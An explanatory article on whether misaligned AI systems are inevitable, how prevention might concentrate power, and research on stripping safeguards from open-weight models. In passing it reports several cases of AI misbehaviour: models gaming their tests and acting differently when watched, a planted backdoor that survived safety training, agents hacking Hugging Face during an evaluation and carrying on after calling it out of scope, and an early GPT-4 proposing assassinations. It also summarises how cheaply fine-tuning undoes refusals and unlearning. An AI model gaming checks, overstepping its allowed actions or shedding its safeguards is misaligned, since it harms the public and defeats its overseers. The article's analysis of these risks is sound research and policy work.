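# Whether misaligned AI systems are inevitable, and whether preventing them risks tyranny

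## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes act against the aims of the people who built them, and people sometimes build or alter such systems to do harm. Both kinds of system are *misaligned* in the broad sense that their behaviour serves aims that their developer or the public would reject. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether anyone can keep misaligned systems from existing. Some say nobody can, because hostile people and states can train their own systems or modify other people's. Others say that prevention (stopping dangerous systems from being built, released, stolen or modified) and mitigation (limiting the damage from those that exist) still reduce the harm and should come first. Still others worry most that prevention strict enough to work might give a government or a few companies dangerous control over everybody else.

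### How developers make a model, and who ends up holding it

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a *weight*, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, the developer's computers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, compare its output with the right answer (for a language model, usually the next piece of a text) and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The finished model is essentially a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file has the model. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, which is one reason a developer can end up with behaviour it did not want.

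*Compute* is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the International AI Safety Report with advisers from more than 30 countries, say the first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can pay.

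*Fine-tuning* a model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. It continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as radiology images for a hospital or conversations in which an assistant follows instructions politely. In one variety, distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in this way. That figure excludes the cost of the student's original training, and distillation alone cannot surpass the best existing models because it relies on a teacher's outputs. Still, the difference in cost between making a model and changing one matters a great deal to the argument about inevitability.

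Developers also add *safeguards*. They fine-tune the model to refuse certain requests, use filters to screen questions and answers, and monitor use to catch abusive customers. How much of this protection remains in place depends on where the weights are. The weights of a closed model stay on the company's machines. Users reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, so the company can watch the traffic, repair a fault for everyone at once or close an account. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model, but through the same controlled service.

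An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. (Journalists often call these models "open source", though strictly that term also requires the training code and data, under a permissive licence.) The download doesn't include the company's filters and monitoring, so they don't apply when someone runs the model on a private computer. It does include the model's trained refusals, but more training can undo them. The developer also can't recall the model after release. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can delete their copies, which hinders casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. Hardly anyone contests this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from companies defending such models, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

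Attackers can also steal closed weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case, though they thought existing security might not stop the best-resourced attackers.

### Two kinds of misaligned system

An *unintentionally misaligned* system departs from what its developer or operator intended. Suppose a company rewards a programming model whenever its code passes a set of automatic tests. If tampering with the tests earns the same reward as solving the problem, training may produce a model that tampers, even though the company didn't want one. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 it became more common for models to exploit loopholes in their evaluations and to distinguish a test from real use, which makes such faults harder to catch before release.

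A *deliberately harmful* system does harm because somebody wants it to, and it may work flawlessly. For example, a fraudster might download an open-weight model, train away its refusals and teach it to write convincing messages that appear to come from a victim's bank.

Whether the fraudster's model counts as "aligned" depends on whose intentions count. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. By that definition, the model is well aligned with the fraudster but harmful to everyone else. The paper calls this the "bad principal problem", where the principal is whoever the system serves. *Aligned AI still poses terrible risk* (Matuschak, 2023) gives the extreme case of an AI perfectly aligned with a terrorist, which could still create a horrific bioweapon.

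An early version of GPT-4 was more dangerous than the finished product because it was more obedient to its user. OpenAI had trained it to be as helpful as possible but had not yet trained it to be harmless. Guest and colleagues quote a tester, Labenz, who posed as an anti-AI radical wanting to slow the technology down. The model proposed assassinating leaders of the field, naming them and giving reasons for each. OpenAI had not built that version for a harmful purpose and never meant to release it.

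The two kinds need different remedies. Better training methods and better tests reduce accidents, and here the developer's interest mostly runs with the public's. Against the fraudster the same research may be useless or worse, because it makes his tool more reliable. What helps there is keeping capable models out of his hands, deterring him, or protecting his victims. So even a complete technical solution to alignment would leave open the question of hostile actors, and most arguments for inevitability rest on hostile actors. (A criminal's system can of course also misfire on the criminal.)

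### Three readings of "inevitable"

People who call misaligned AI inevitable may mean any of three claims, and the evidence needed for each is quite different.

The weakest version of the inevitability claim is that *some* misaligned system will exist, which is already true. Any model that games its tests is misaligned, and so is the early GPT-4 if the term covers systems that will help anyone pursue harmful aims. This has very little bearing on policy, since a weak model that misbehaves may do no more damage than any other faulty program.

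A stronger claim is that a *highly capable* misaligned system will exist. This claim depends on what "capable" means. If it means matching the best models of the day (*frontier models*), a hostile group has to keep pace with companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars, or steal from them. If it means being able to give real help with, say, a biological weapon, the required level of capability stays fixed while the cost of reaching it may fall. Bengio and colleagues observe that distillation and methods for spreading training across many separate machines already let less wealthy developers build powerful systems. Many hostile people could therefore eventually hold a dangerous model even if none of them holds the best model in a given year.

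The strongest claim is that a misaligned system will cause a *catastrophe*. Proving that capable models will spread does not establish this, because a deliberate attack also requires someone who wants the result, can get the materials and skills the model cannot supply, and can get past the defences. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to assess how much material barriers still hold back people trying to make biological weapons, and they are uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cyberspace.

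The word "inevitable" can also mislead, because a claim of inevitability is no guide to action without a date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent every year, independently of the years before. The chance is about 65 per cent over ten years and approaches certainty given enough time. If some measure cuts the yearly chance to 2 per cent, the ten-year figure drops to about 18 per cent, but the chance still approaches certainty over a long enough period. Catastrophe is "inevitable" in the long run in both cases, yet almost nobody would be indifferent between them.

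### Tyranny, market power and ordinary regulation

People also use "tyranny" too broadly. Ordinary regulation sets conditions on an activity, under laws that a court can review and a legislature can repeal. One example is a rule that developers must test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before selling it. Such a rule may be bad, because it is slow or expensive, without threatening anyone's liberty. The investor David Sacks accused Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of wanting a "DMV for AI" (the DMV is the American office that issues driving licences). As it stands, that is a complaint about bureaucracy, and Kahn (2026) replied in *Fortune* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

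Market concentration means that a few firms sell most of what customers need, so they can charge too much, lock customers in and neglect quality. The Microsoft letter refers to this danger when it warns of critical technology "in the hands of a few providers".

*Concentrated control* is a further step, in which so few officials or companies hold power over AI that others cannot check them. It becomes *tyranny* when they use that power to rule people without accountability and in a way that is hard to reverse. An example would be a government whose police run models that no one else may run, use them to find and silence opponents, and ignore any court that objects.

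A licensing scheme may protect established firms from newcomers, and a government can more easily pressure a market with few suppliers. *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, a July 2026 Hindustan Times editorial, makes the second point about countries that rent their AI from abroad, where dependence on a single supplier "lets one government switch off national capability overnight". But each step from licensing to tyranny needs its own evidence, since neither high prices nor a testing requirement shows that despotism will follow.

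### The positions, and how people combine them

Those who think misaligned AI systems are inevitable argue that prevention has to work in every country, at every company and for every set of dangerous model weights, year after year, whereas a *threat actor* (a person, group or state that seeks to use AI to do harm) needs only one gap. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, and fine-tuning them costs little. A state that trains models in secret for its own army is beyond the reach of other countries' laws. On this view, trying to stop such systems mostly delays them, and the money should go to defending against them.

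Defenders of prevention reply that it is worth delaying misaligned systems and keeping them rare, even if some will eventually exist. How much harm these systems do depends on how many there are, how capable they are, who has them and how well prepared everyone else is, and policy can affect each of these. Guest and colleagues propose that governments block malicious actors from large computing clusters and limit the open release of the most powerful models. Their plan also includes mitigation, by punishing misuse and hardening society against it. Policing can be useful without being complete, as with forgery, where police never catch every forger but shops still accept cash. The comparison is limited, because a single engineered pandemic could do far more damage than a single forged banknote. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether harm grows with the number of dangerous systems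 or whether one would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

If a single misaligned AI system would be enough to cause a catastrophe, prevention has to be nearly perfect, and the worry about tyranny is strongest in that case. To stop every dangerous training run, an authority would have to know who is computing what, on which chips, and be able to intervene. Somebody would also have to hold the models that everyone else is denied. The more powerful AI is, the more power those holders would have, and the harder it would be for voters or courts to take it back. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, warned that such controls could do more harm than the dangers they are meant to prevent.

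These positions address different questions: what will happen, what is worth doing, and what harm that might cause. One person can therefore hold parts of all of them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, grants that developers lose control once they publish weights, but still thinks export controls can work at the right chokepoints. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers licences for weights and wants any such regime to include the protections of American free-speech law, whether or not weights count as speech. Howard thinks both that controls on models will leak and that they will concentrate power. These views are compatible because a rule can fail to stop thieves and rich states while still binding everyone else.

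In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei said his main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models and use them for lasting military superiority or for repression at home. Such a government could do this without the help of safety rules, and keeping advanced chips out of its hands is meant to prevent it. Amodei rejected a ban on open-weight models, calling those without dangerous capabilities a public good, and asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagrees with the signatories of the Microsoft letter mainly about whether broad access would strengthen defenders, as they expect. He thinks it at least as likely to favour attackers, especially in biology, where a model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years to organise.

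### From licensing to open weights, 2023 to 2026

The dispute took roughly its present form in the summer of 2023, when the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards and licences for the most capable models, and Howard published his reply. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, and that August OpenAI published its first open-weight models since 2019. In early June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar non-Americans from its two strongest models, both closed, and Anthropic took them offline for everyone, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that the government lifted its controls on one of them, Fable, around the start of July.

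Attention then moved to open weights. In July the White House was leaning towards bans on particular Chinese open models, according to a *New York Times* report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The Microsoft letter followed on 24 July, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies behind it. Google and OpenAI signed within days, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and published Amodei's statement on 27 July. In November Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, were still asking whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models.

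## Arguments about whether misaligned systems can be prevented

### Many actors, each with a small chance

The simplest argument for inevitability starts from the number of people and organisations that will be able to produce a dangerous AI system. Each has some small chance of doing so in a given year, and nobody can bring that chance to zero for all of them. So somebody will do it before long, even if nearly everyone behaves well.

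If each of N actors independently has a yearly chance p of producing a dangerous system, the chance that a particular actor does not is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one dangerous system in the year is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. With an invented p of 0.1 per cent, the results are:

| Actors | Chance within one year | Chance within ten years | Time until the chance passes 50% |
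|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.5% | 69 years |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 7 years |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 8 months |

If a policy cuts the number of actors from 1,000 to 100, it takes ten years instead of one to reach the same 63 per cent chance, because a hundred actors need ten years to make as many attempts as a thousand make in one. The formula used to argue that misaligned systems are inevitable can therefore also be used to estimate the benefit of prevention.

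The conclusion depends on p, which nobody has measured. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) cites a model by Cooper in which each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance every year of releasing a biological agent with 50 per cent mortality. That implies about a thousand releases a year, a figure based more on the guessed probability than on anything known about people.

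The assumption of independence is also questionable, because many actors would start from the same open-weight model and follow the same published method, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. If all 1,000 always did, the chance of any dangerous system in a given year would be 0.1 per cent instead of 63 per cent, but a thousand would appear at once. The true pattern presumably lies somewhere between, with quiet stretches and then a burst after some release or discovery. In that case, stopping one release could be worth more than policing hundreds of people. The formula also keeps N and p fixed, although both may rise as the technology gets cheaper.

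The actors don't have to be hostile, either. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas considered agents who all want the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. They showed that if each agent acts on its own judgement, somebody takes the step more often than is best. Suppose ten careful companies each estimate whether publishing a certain model would do more good than harm. Their estimates will differ, and one favourable estimate is enough for the model to be published, so the most optimistic company in effect decides for all ten. An agreement to defer to the group's judgement might solve this problem, and it is a mild form of prevention that requires no surveillance.

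### Howard's containment argument

A defender of prevention can answer the arithmetic by promising to keep N small. Howard argues that nobody can. His argument, put as premises and a conclusion, is roughly this:

1. Nobody can make a general-purpose model safe against every misuse, so the only way to rule out misuse is to deny people direct access to the model.
2. Weights are just numbers. Thieves can obtain them through blackmail, bribery or deception, and then copy them for nothing.
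3. Any organisation with about $100 million to spend can train a model of its own.
4. Everybody else can pool home computers over the internet, since the chips that run games also train models.
5. Therefore controls on models and compute will fail, unless governments are prepared to monitor every computer and bomb unauthorised data centres.

Howard wrote this in July 2023, and some parts have held up better than others. The danger from theft depends on who steals the weights. A criminal might sell them to anyone, but an intelligence service that stole a frontier model for its own country's advantage would have little reason to publish it. If it kept the model secret, only one more party would have access.

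Howard is right that $100 million is well within the means of most governments and large companies, but that price excludes almost every terrorist group and lone fraudster. A company that can pay it is about the easiest kind of actor for a regulator to reach, because it has an address, bank accounts and something to lose. The main difficulty is with states, though there are few of them.

That filter may not last. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, describes current policy as resting on a "Big Compute" picture, in which dangerous models need huge data centres that are expensive, visible and few. He lists five developments that could undermine it: smaller models, models trained out of sight, models that others augment after release, training spread over scattered machines, and open weights. He cites a projection that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability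 will fall about a thousandfold in five years. If it does, a price that keeps nearly everyone out today will later keep out very few. Kembery allows that progress on small models could stall. But compute controls that work now could become useless against the same capability within a decade.

Howard's weakest premise is that volunteers could train a large model on their home computers. His precedents, Folding@home and SETI@home, gave volunteers separate pieces of scientific calculation that their machines could finish independently. Training a large model requires the machines to exchange weight updates repeatedly, and home connections are slow. Researchers have found ways to reduce that traffic, so slow connections don't rule it out. Still, a campaign that has to recruit tens of thousands of gamers could hardly be kept secret. Volunteers who thought a ban on open models was unjust might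 defeat it this way, but someone planning a mass killing would be unlikely to choose such a public method.

Howard wants governments to regulate the use of AI instead of its development. People who do harm with a model would be liable for it, companies would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would secure things like chemical laboratories. If a benchtop DNA printer could help someone make a pathogen, he writes, securing all such printers would be a big job but a much smaller one than restricting every computer. This is a good point, because a secured printer obstructs thieves, states and hobbyists, wherever they got their model. Liability is less effective because it deters only people whom a court can find and who worry about being caught.

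He also holds that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself, since a model does nothing until somebody uses it. That became harder to maintain in 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR classed this as a misalignment incident. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but concluded that the agents should continue, since the task was impossible and others were doing the same. If a test counts as use, then rules about use have to apply inside the developer's laboratory, which Howard wanted to avoid.

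The remaining part of the containment argument is that controls will not keep powerful models from the richest and most determined actors. Howard calls such controls "pointless and ineffective" partly because he fears the power of whoever still has full access. That objection is different from the claim that controls leave the number of dangerous systems unchanged.

### Whether any test can show that a model is aligned

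Another argument for inevitability does not depend on malicious actors. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (*Scientific American*, January 2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan argued that developers cannot know whether their own models are aligned. Testers can observe a language model in only a finite number of the practically unlimited situations it could face. They cannot safely test some of the most important ones, such as giving it real control over critical infrastructure. Any finite record of good behaviour is also consistent with infinitely many rules that the model might have learned.

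One such rule is "tell humans the truth". Another is "tell humans the truth until you gain power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie". A model following either rule would behave the same way until that moment, so no earlier test can show which one it follows. (The date has passed, but any later date would work as well.) Arvan thinks studying a model's inner workings doesn't help either, because that evidence is also finite.

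The example has the same form as Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", a puzzle about scientific reasoning. A thing is "grue" if it is green when examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue, yet nobody expects emeralds examined after that date to be blue. If fitting the same data were enough to make two rules equally credible, engineers could not know that a bridge will carry traffic next year. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that the riddle depends on a perfect symmetry between the two descriptions, and that this dependence undermines its claim to be new. Arvan's two rules are not symmetrical in any obvious way, because a model that will one day switch to lying must also contain a trigger and some means of checking for it, and training would have to put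 them there.

However, some models already behave differently when tested, whereas an emerald's colour doesn't depend on whether a jeweller is looking, and this difference supports Arvan's argument. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove a trigger that the experimenters had planted, which made a model misbehave only when its prompt contained a particular text. Experiments are needed to find out how often ordinary training produces such a trigger by accident, because counting infinite possibilities can't establish that.

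Some authors have looked for a proof in computer science instead. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) starts from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Someone with a perfect alignment checker could take any program, build a system that runs it in isolation and does something harmful once the program stops, and then check whether that system is safe. The result would show whether the original program ever stops. Since Turing proved that this can't be determined for all programs, a perfect checker can't exist.

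Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, so it does not rule out checking every possible state of a real computer, whose memory is finite. But such a check is infeasible in practice. A computer with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, which for only 300 bits is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) accounts for both unlimited and finite memory. Its theorem is that no universal procedure can certify a highly expressive AGI, meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's, "infallibly, completely, and tractably".

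Each of those adverbs states a requirement that could be relaxed. A regulator could give up completeness and refuse every system it can't verify, including some that are safe. A developer could build systems that are easier to check than the average program. Großmann thinks general guarantees are unattainable but grants that these are worst-case results and that particular restricted systems may be perfectly checkable.

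Engineers rarely demand proof that a system is safe. Testing can't show that ordinary software is free of bugs either, a limit that *On Controllability of AI* (2020) traces through decades of writing on computing, yet airlines fly aircraft that rely on such software. Engineers choose a tolerable rate of failure and design to stay below it. The best reply to Arvan is that the risk only has to be acceptable, and a finite number of tests can provide evidence about whether it is.

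The reply is sound, but it is harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that most AI research shows what a system can do on average, while safety research has to show that a system won't do certain things even when people try to make it. Scale adds to the difficulty, because a model that fails dangerously once in a million uses would fail ten times a day if it were used ten million times a day.

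Engineers usually reach very low failure rates by combining several safeguards, but how well this works depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. In Dung and Mai's example, ten safeguards each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which such techniques might fail, and concluded tentatively that many techniques share the same weaknesses. One is that a safe system may perform worse or cost more, which tempts developers to skip the safeguard whatever its design. Developers therefore can't show that the combined risk is acceptable just by multiplying the failure rates.

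*The Alignment Trap* (2025), a preprint, makes the much stronger claim that alignment is impossible even if one tolerates a small error. One of its theorems is that safe policies have "measure zero" among all possible policies, so a random draw would never find one. But training isn't a random draw, and other methods can find members of a measure-zero set. Whole numbers, for example, have measure zero among the real numbers, and people find them easily. A result of this sort therefore doesn't refute the engineer, though it may still be a warning about how precise training has to be.

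People who accept Arvan's proof still have reasons to act. Arvan thinks people can get adequate behaviour from AI the way they get it from each other, through police, armies and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad conduct. Others conclude that people should not yet build a very powerful system if they can't tell whether it is safe.

### The case for putting prevention first

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, take that second view. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose governance team has also drafted a treaty to halt dangerous AI development. They compare four courses the world might take. In one, countries together build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop frontier development, and eventually use it. In another, the American government races to build advanced AI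 and then controls everyone else's. Under a "light touch", private companies carry on much as now. In the last, rival states slow one another down by threatening sabotage. These are the two authors' own ratings of the dangers:

| Course | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
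| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements, and people who expect less danger from AI would fill in the table differently. Barnett and Scher also say that a halt would be difficult to implement and is incomplete as a strategy. It would give researchers time, possibly decades, in which they could learn to build such systems with justified confidence. Barnett and Scher want countries to build the off switch now, before anyone has agreed to use it, so that governments have the option if they later decide they need it.

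A temporary delay can still be worthwhile. In the invented example above, cutting the number of actors from 1,000 to 100 moved the even-odds point from eight months to seven years. In seven years, a legislature can pass laws and a laboratory can test a new training method, but neither will get far in eight months. If everyone does no more with the seven years than they would have done with the eight months, the delay only postpones the harm, though people still gain the extra years of life.

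Raising the cost of a dangerous technology can put it out of reach of many actors at once. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives an example from biotechnology. From 2008 to 2015, about 180,000 people each published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance each year of creating a plague that ends civilisation, the median survival time for civilisation would be 3.8 years. If the work also required so much capital that only 2,755 entities could attempt it, the median would be 251 years.

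That comparison somewhat overstates how well prevention works, because it gives the remaining groups the same small chance of producing a dangerous system as the ones that dropped out. Expensive barriers stop poor or casual groups but not rich, determined ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten well-funded groups each have a 5 per cent yearly chance of producing a dangerous system and 990 weaker ones each have a 0.05 per cent chance. Together they have about a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one in a year. A rule that stops all 990 weaker groups lowers this to about 40 per cent, which is a real gain but much smaller than one would expect from removing 99 per cent of the groups.

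The strong actors matter most if the first very capable systems are the dangerous ones. Barnett and Scher regard loss of human control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. They define superintelligence as AI that far surpasses humanity in every strategically important activity. If they are right, the first such system could decide the outcome, and it would not matter how many people could build one ten years later. At first, only a few companies and states could build one, in large data centres that others can see, so prevention would be most feasible when it is most needed. The argument is weaker if capability grows gradually and several rivals stay close together, since no single system would then have a decisive lead.

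Defenders can also use the time, but how much they gain depends on the threat. A software company can repair a flaw within days of learning about it. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on better defences alone, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. If so, a delay of a few months would help protect software but do very little to protect people from an engineered virus.

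The "bad principal problem" is a further reason for prevention, because better alignment doesn't help against someone who wants to do harm. Guest and colleagues also describe a "dangerous valley", which involves no malice. A developer gets the profit from releasing a model but bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong. The developer might keep an obviously unsafe model in the laboratory, but a modest improvement in safety can make release worthwhile for the developer while the model is still too dangerous for everyone else. Guest and colleagues propose licensing, so that a regulator can block such a release, and strong security around weights, so that a more reckless group can't steal the model and release it anyway.

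Another objection is that safety work may make things worse. *AI Safety* (2024) illustrates this with a rock climber who is bound to fall eventually. Equipment that lets him climb higher makes the fall deadlier. By the same reasoning, safeguards that prevent small AI failures let people build more powerful systems, which makes the eventual failure larger. The argument does identify a danger in safeguards that mainly make further development look acceptable, a danger similar to Guest and colleagues' valley. But it assumes that the climber must fall, so it can't show that catastrophe is inevitable. It is also a weaker objection to halting AI development than to adding safeguards, since a halt would be like staying on the ground.

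### From "some will exist" to "prevention is pointless"

Prevention can be worthwhile even if some dangerous systems appear whatever anyone does. Suppose each actor has an independent 0.1 per cent chance per year of producing a dangerous system, and a policy reduces the number of actors from 1,000 to 100. Dangerous systems would then appear on average once every ten years instead of once a year. If harm is proportional to the number of systems, the policy avoids nine-tenths of it. If one system is enough for a catastrophe, the policy cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe from 63 per cent to 9.5 per cent. People who think one system would be fatal have, if anything, more reason to want that reduction.

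Preventing some misaligned systems is pointless if doing so doesn't reduce the danger. A licensing law might stop 900 of 1,000 developers, but if all 900 were harmless hobbyists, the risk would not fall. It could even rise if some of them had been finding and reporting flaws. Prevention can also do more harm than good, by sacrificing benefits or restricting liberty. These are objections to particular measures, and they require evidence about who the measure stops and what harm it does. The fact that some systems will get through doesn't establish either objection.

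It is harder to show that prevention should come first. When the probabilities are small, the yearly risk of catastrophe is roughly the number of actors, times the chance that each creates a dangerous system that year, times the chance that such a system causes a catastrophe. Halving the number of actors halves the risk, but so does halving the last factor with better defences, and if defences are cheaper, the money should go to them. The better reason for starting with prevention is that some failures of prevention are permanent. A government that delays a model's release can allow it the next year, but it cannot take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

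The case for delaying AI development doesn't justify neglecting mitigation in the meantime. Some defences take many years to build, so a government persuaded by that case would have to start on the slowest ones immediately. Großmann criticises MIRI for treating alignment as something researchers can solve once and for all before development resumes, and warns that waiting for a solution that may never come would hold up measures people already need.

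## Experiments on whether safeguards survive modification

Some experiments test whether safeguards can survive when someone with a model's weights tries to remove them. If safeguards can, a company could publish a capable model without also equipping fraudsters and terrorists, and the case for restricting open-weight releases would be much weaker. Researchers act as the attackers in these experiments, mostly using small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

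### What remains after a download

The filters and monitoring around a closed model don't come with downloaded weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can publish its filters with the weights, but anyone running the model can switch them off.

Developers sometimes need to withdraw a model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the old one. OpenAI would not be able to recall gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, in the same way. Casper and colleagues say people were downloading it over 3 million times a month.

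Unprotected open models can also make closed models less secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed models, and that the closed models' providers might notice the same probing if it happened on their own service.

The more effort it takes to undo a safeguard in a model's weights, the more tamper-resistant it is. Researchers often measure this effort in training *steps*. In each step, the computer runs a small batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights once. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make undoing them laborious.

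### Making a model forget

Developers usually let a model learn dangerous facts along with everything else and try to suppress them afterwards. They can train it to refuse, or try *unlearning*, which aims to remove the knowledge or make it unusable. One leading method, circuit breaking, uses training to scramble the model's internal processing of harmful material while keeping its processing of ordinary text the same.

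People who invent defences against modification often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but the results are much worse when others attack them. Casper and colleagues say that the best defence in such outside tests lasted only several hundred training steps, and that leading methods have repeatedly failed within dozens. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which few developers would accept in a product.

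One reason for the gap is that a defence that withstands one form of tampering may fail against another. *TamperBench* (2026) compares 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, under nine kinds of tampering, and tunes each attack to each model, as a patient attacker would. Defences that developers added after the main training largely failed.

Another reason is that evaluations typically give the attacker a fixed amount of training, although someone who has the weights can carry on. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six defences on four models and kept the same attack going for three passes through the harmful data. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model ended up more harmful than it had been at release. Some defences delayed or disrupted the attack, but in the most aggressive runs on Llama-3.1, the defended models ended up almost as harmful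 as the undefended one.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a likely explanation for why safeguards added by fine-tuning are easy to remove. In earlier work, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top, so an attacker only has to remove the wrapper. People with no hostile purpose can also remove it. When O'Brien and colleagues trained circuit-broken models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the protection quickly stopped working.

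A developer could also release most of a model's weights but protect a small part that is critical to safety, for instance by encrypting it. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) considers such releases but leaves out attackers who delete, bypass or replace the protected part, on the grounds that this takes substantially more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That assumption may be reasonable for casual misusers, but determined ones are the main worry. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and researchers don't yet understand how much harder this gets as models grow. Because these releases are only partly open, they also lose some of the benefits people want from open weights.

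### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous material at all. An attacker would then have to teach the model the subject, which should take longer than restoring suppressed knowledge.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Before training, they removed documents related to dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which made up about 8 per cent of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed from the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

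The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need. On the standard version of this test, always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, compared with an expected 25 per cent for blind guessing, so they used cleaned-up versions. In the harder one, where the model can't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

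O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens. The models still showed substantial resistance, more than ten times what the best defences added after training had achieved.

Even with the tenfold improvement, the attack is inexpensive. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. The researchers think good training material may be harder to find. Their own attack used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents, from a project whose creators reported spending over $200,000, including the work of writing the tests. Dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much harder, or how much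 of it an attacker would need. If data is the bottleneck, filtering should obstruct a lone amateur far more than a state weapons programme with its own scientists and archives.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only by reading the right scientific abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the passage, the user could have found it too, so the model adds little. This seems right for a single fact but is less clear for a long project, where much of the work is knowing what to look for. Casper and colleagues expect a model ignorant of a field to search it less well than a knowledgeable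 one, as is true of people, but they know of no direct test on large models.

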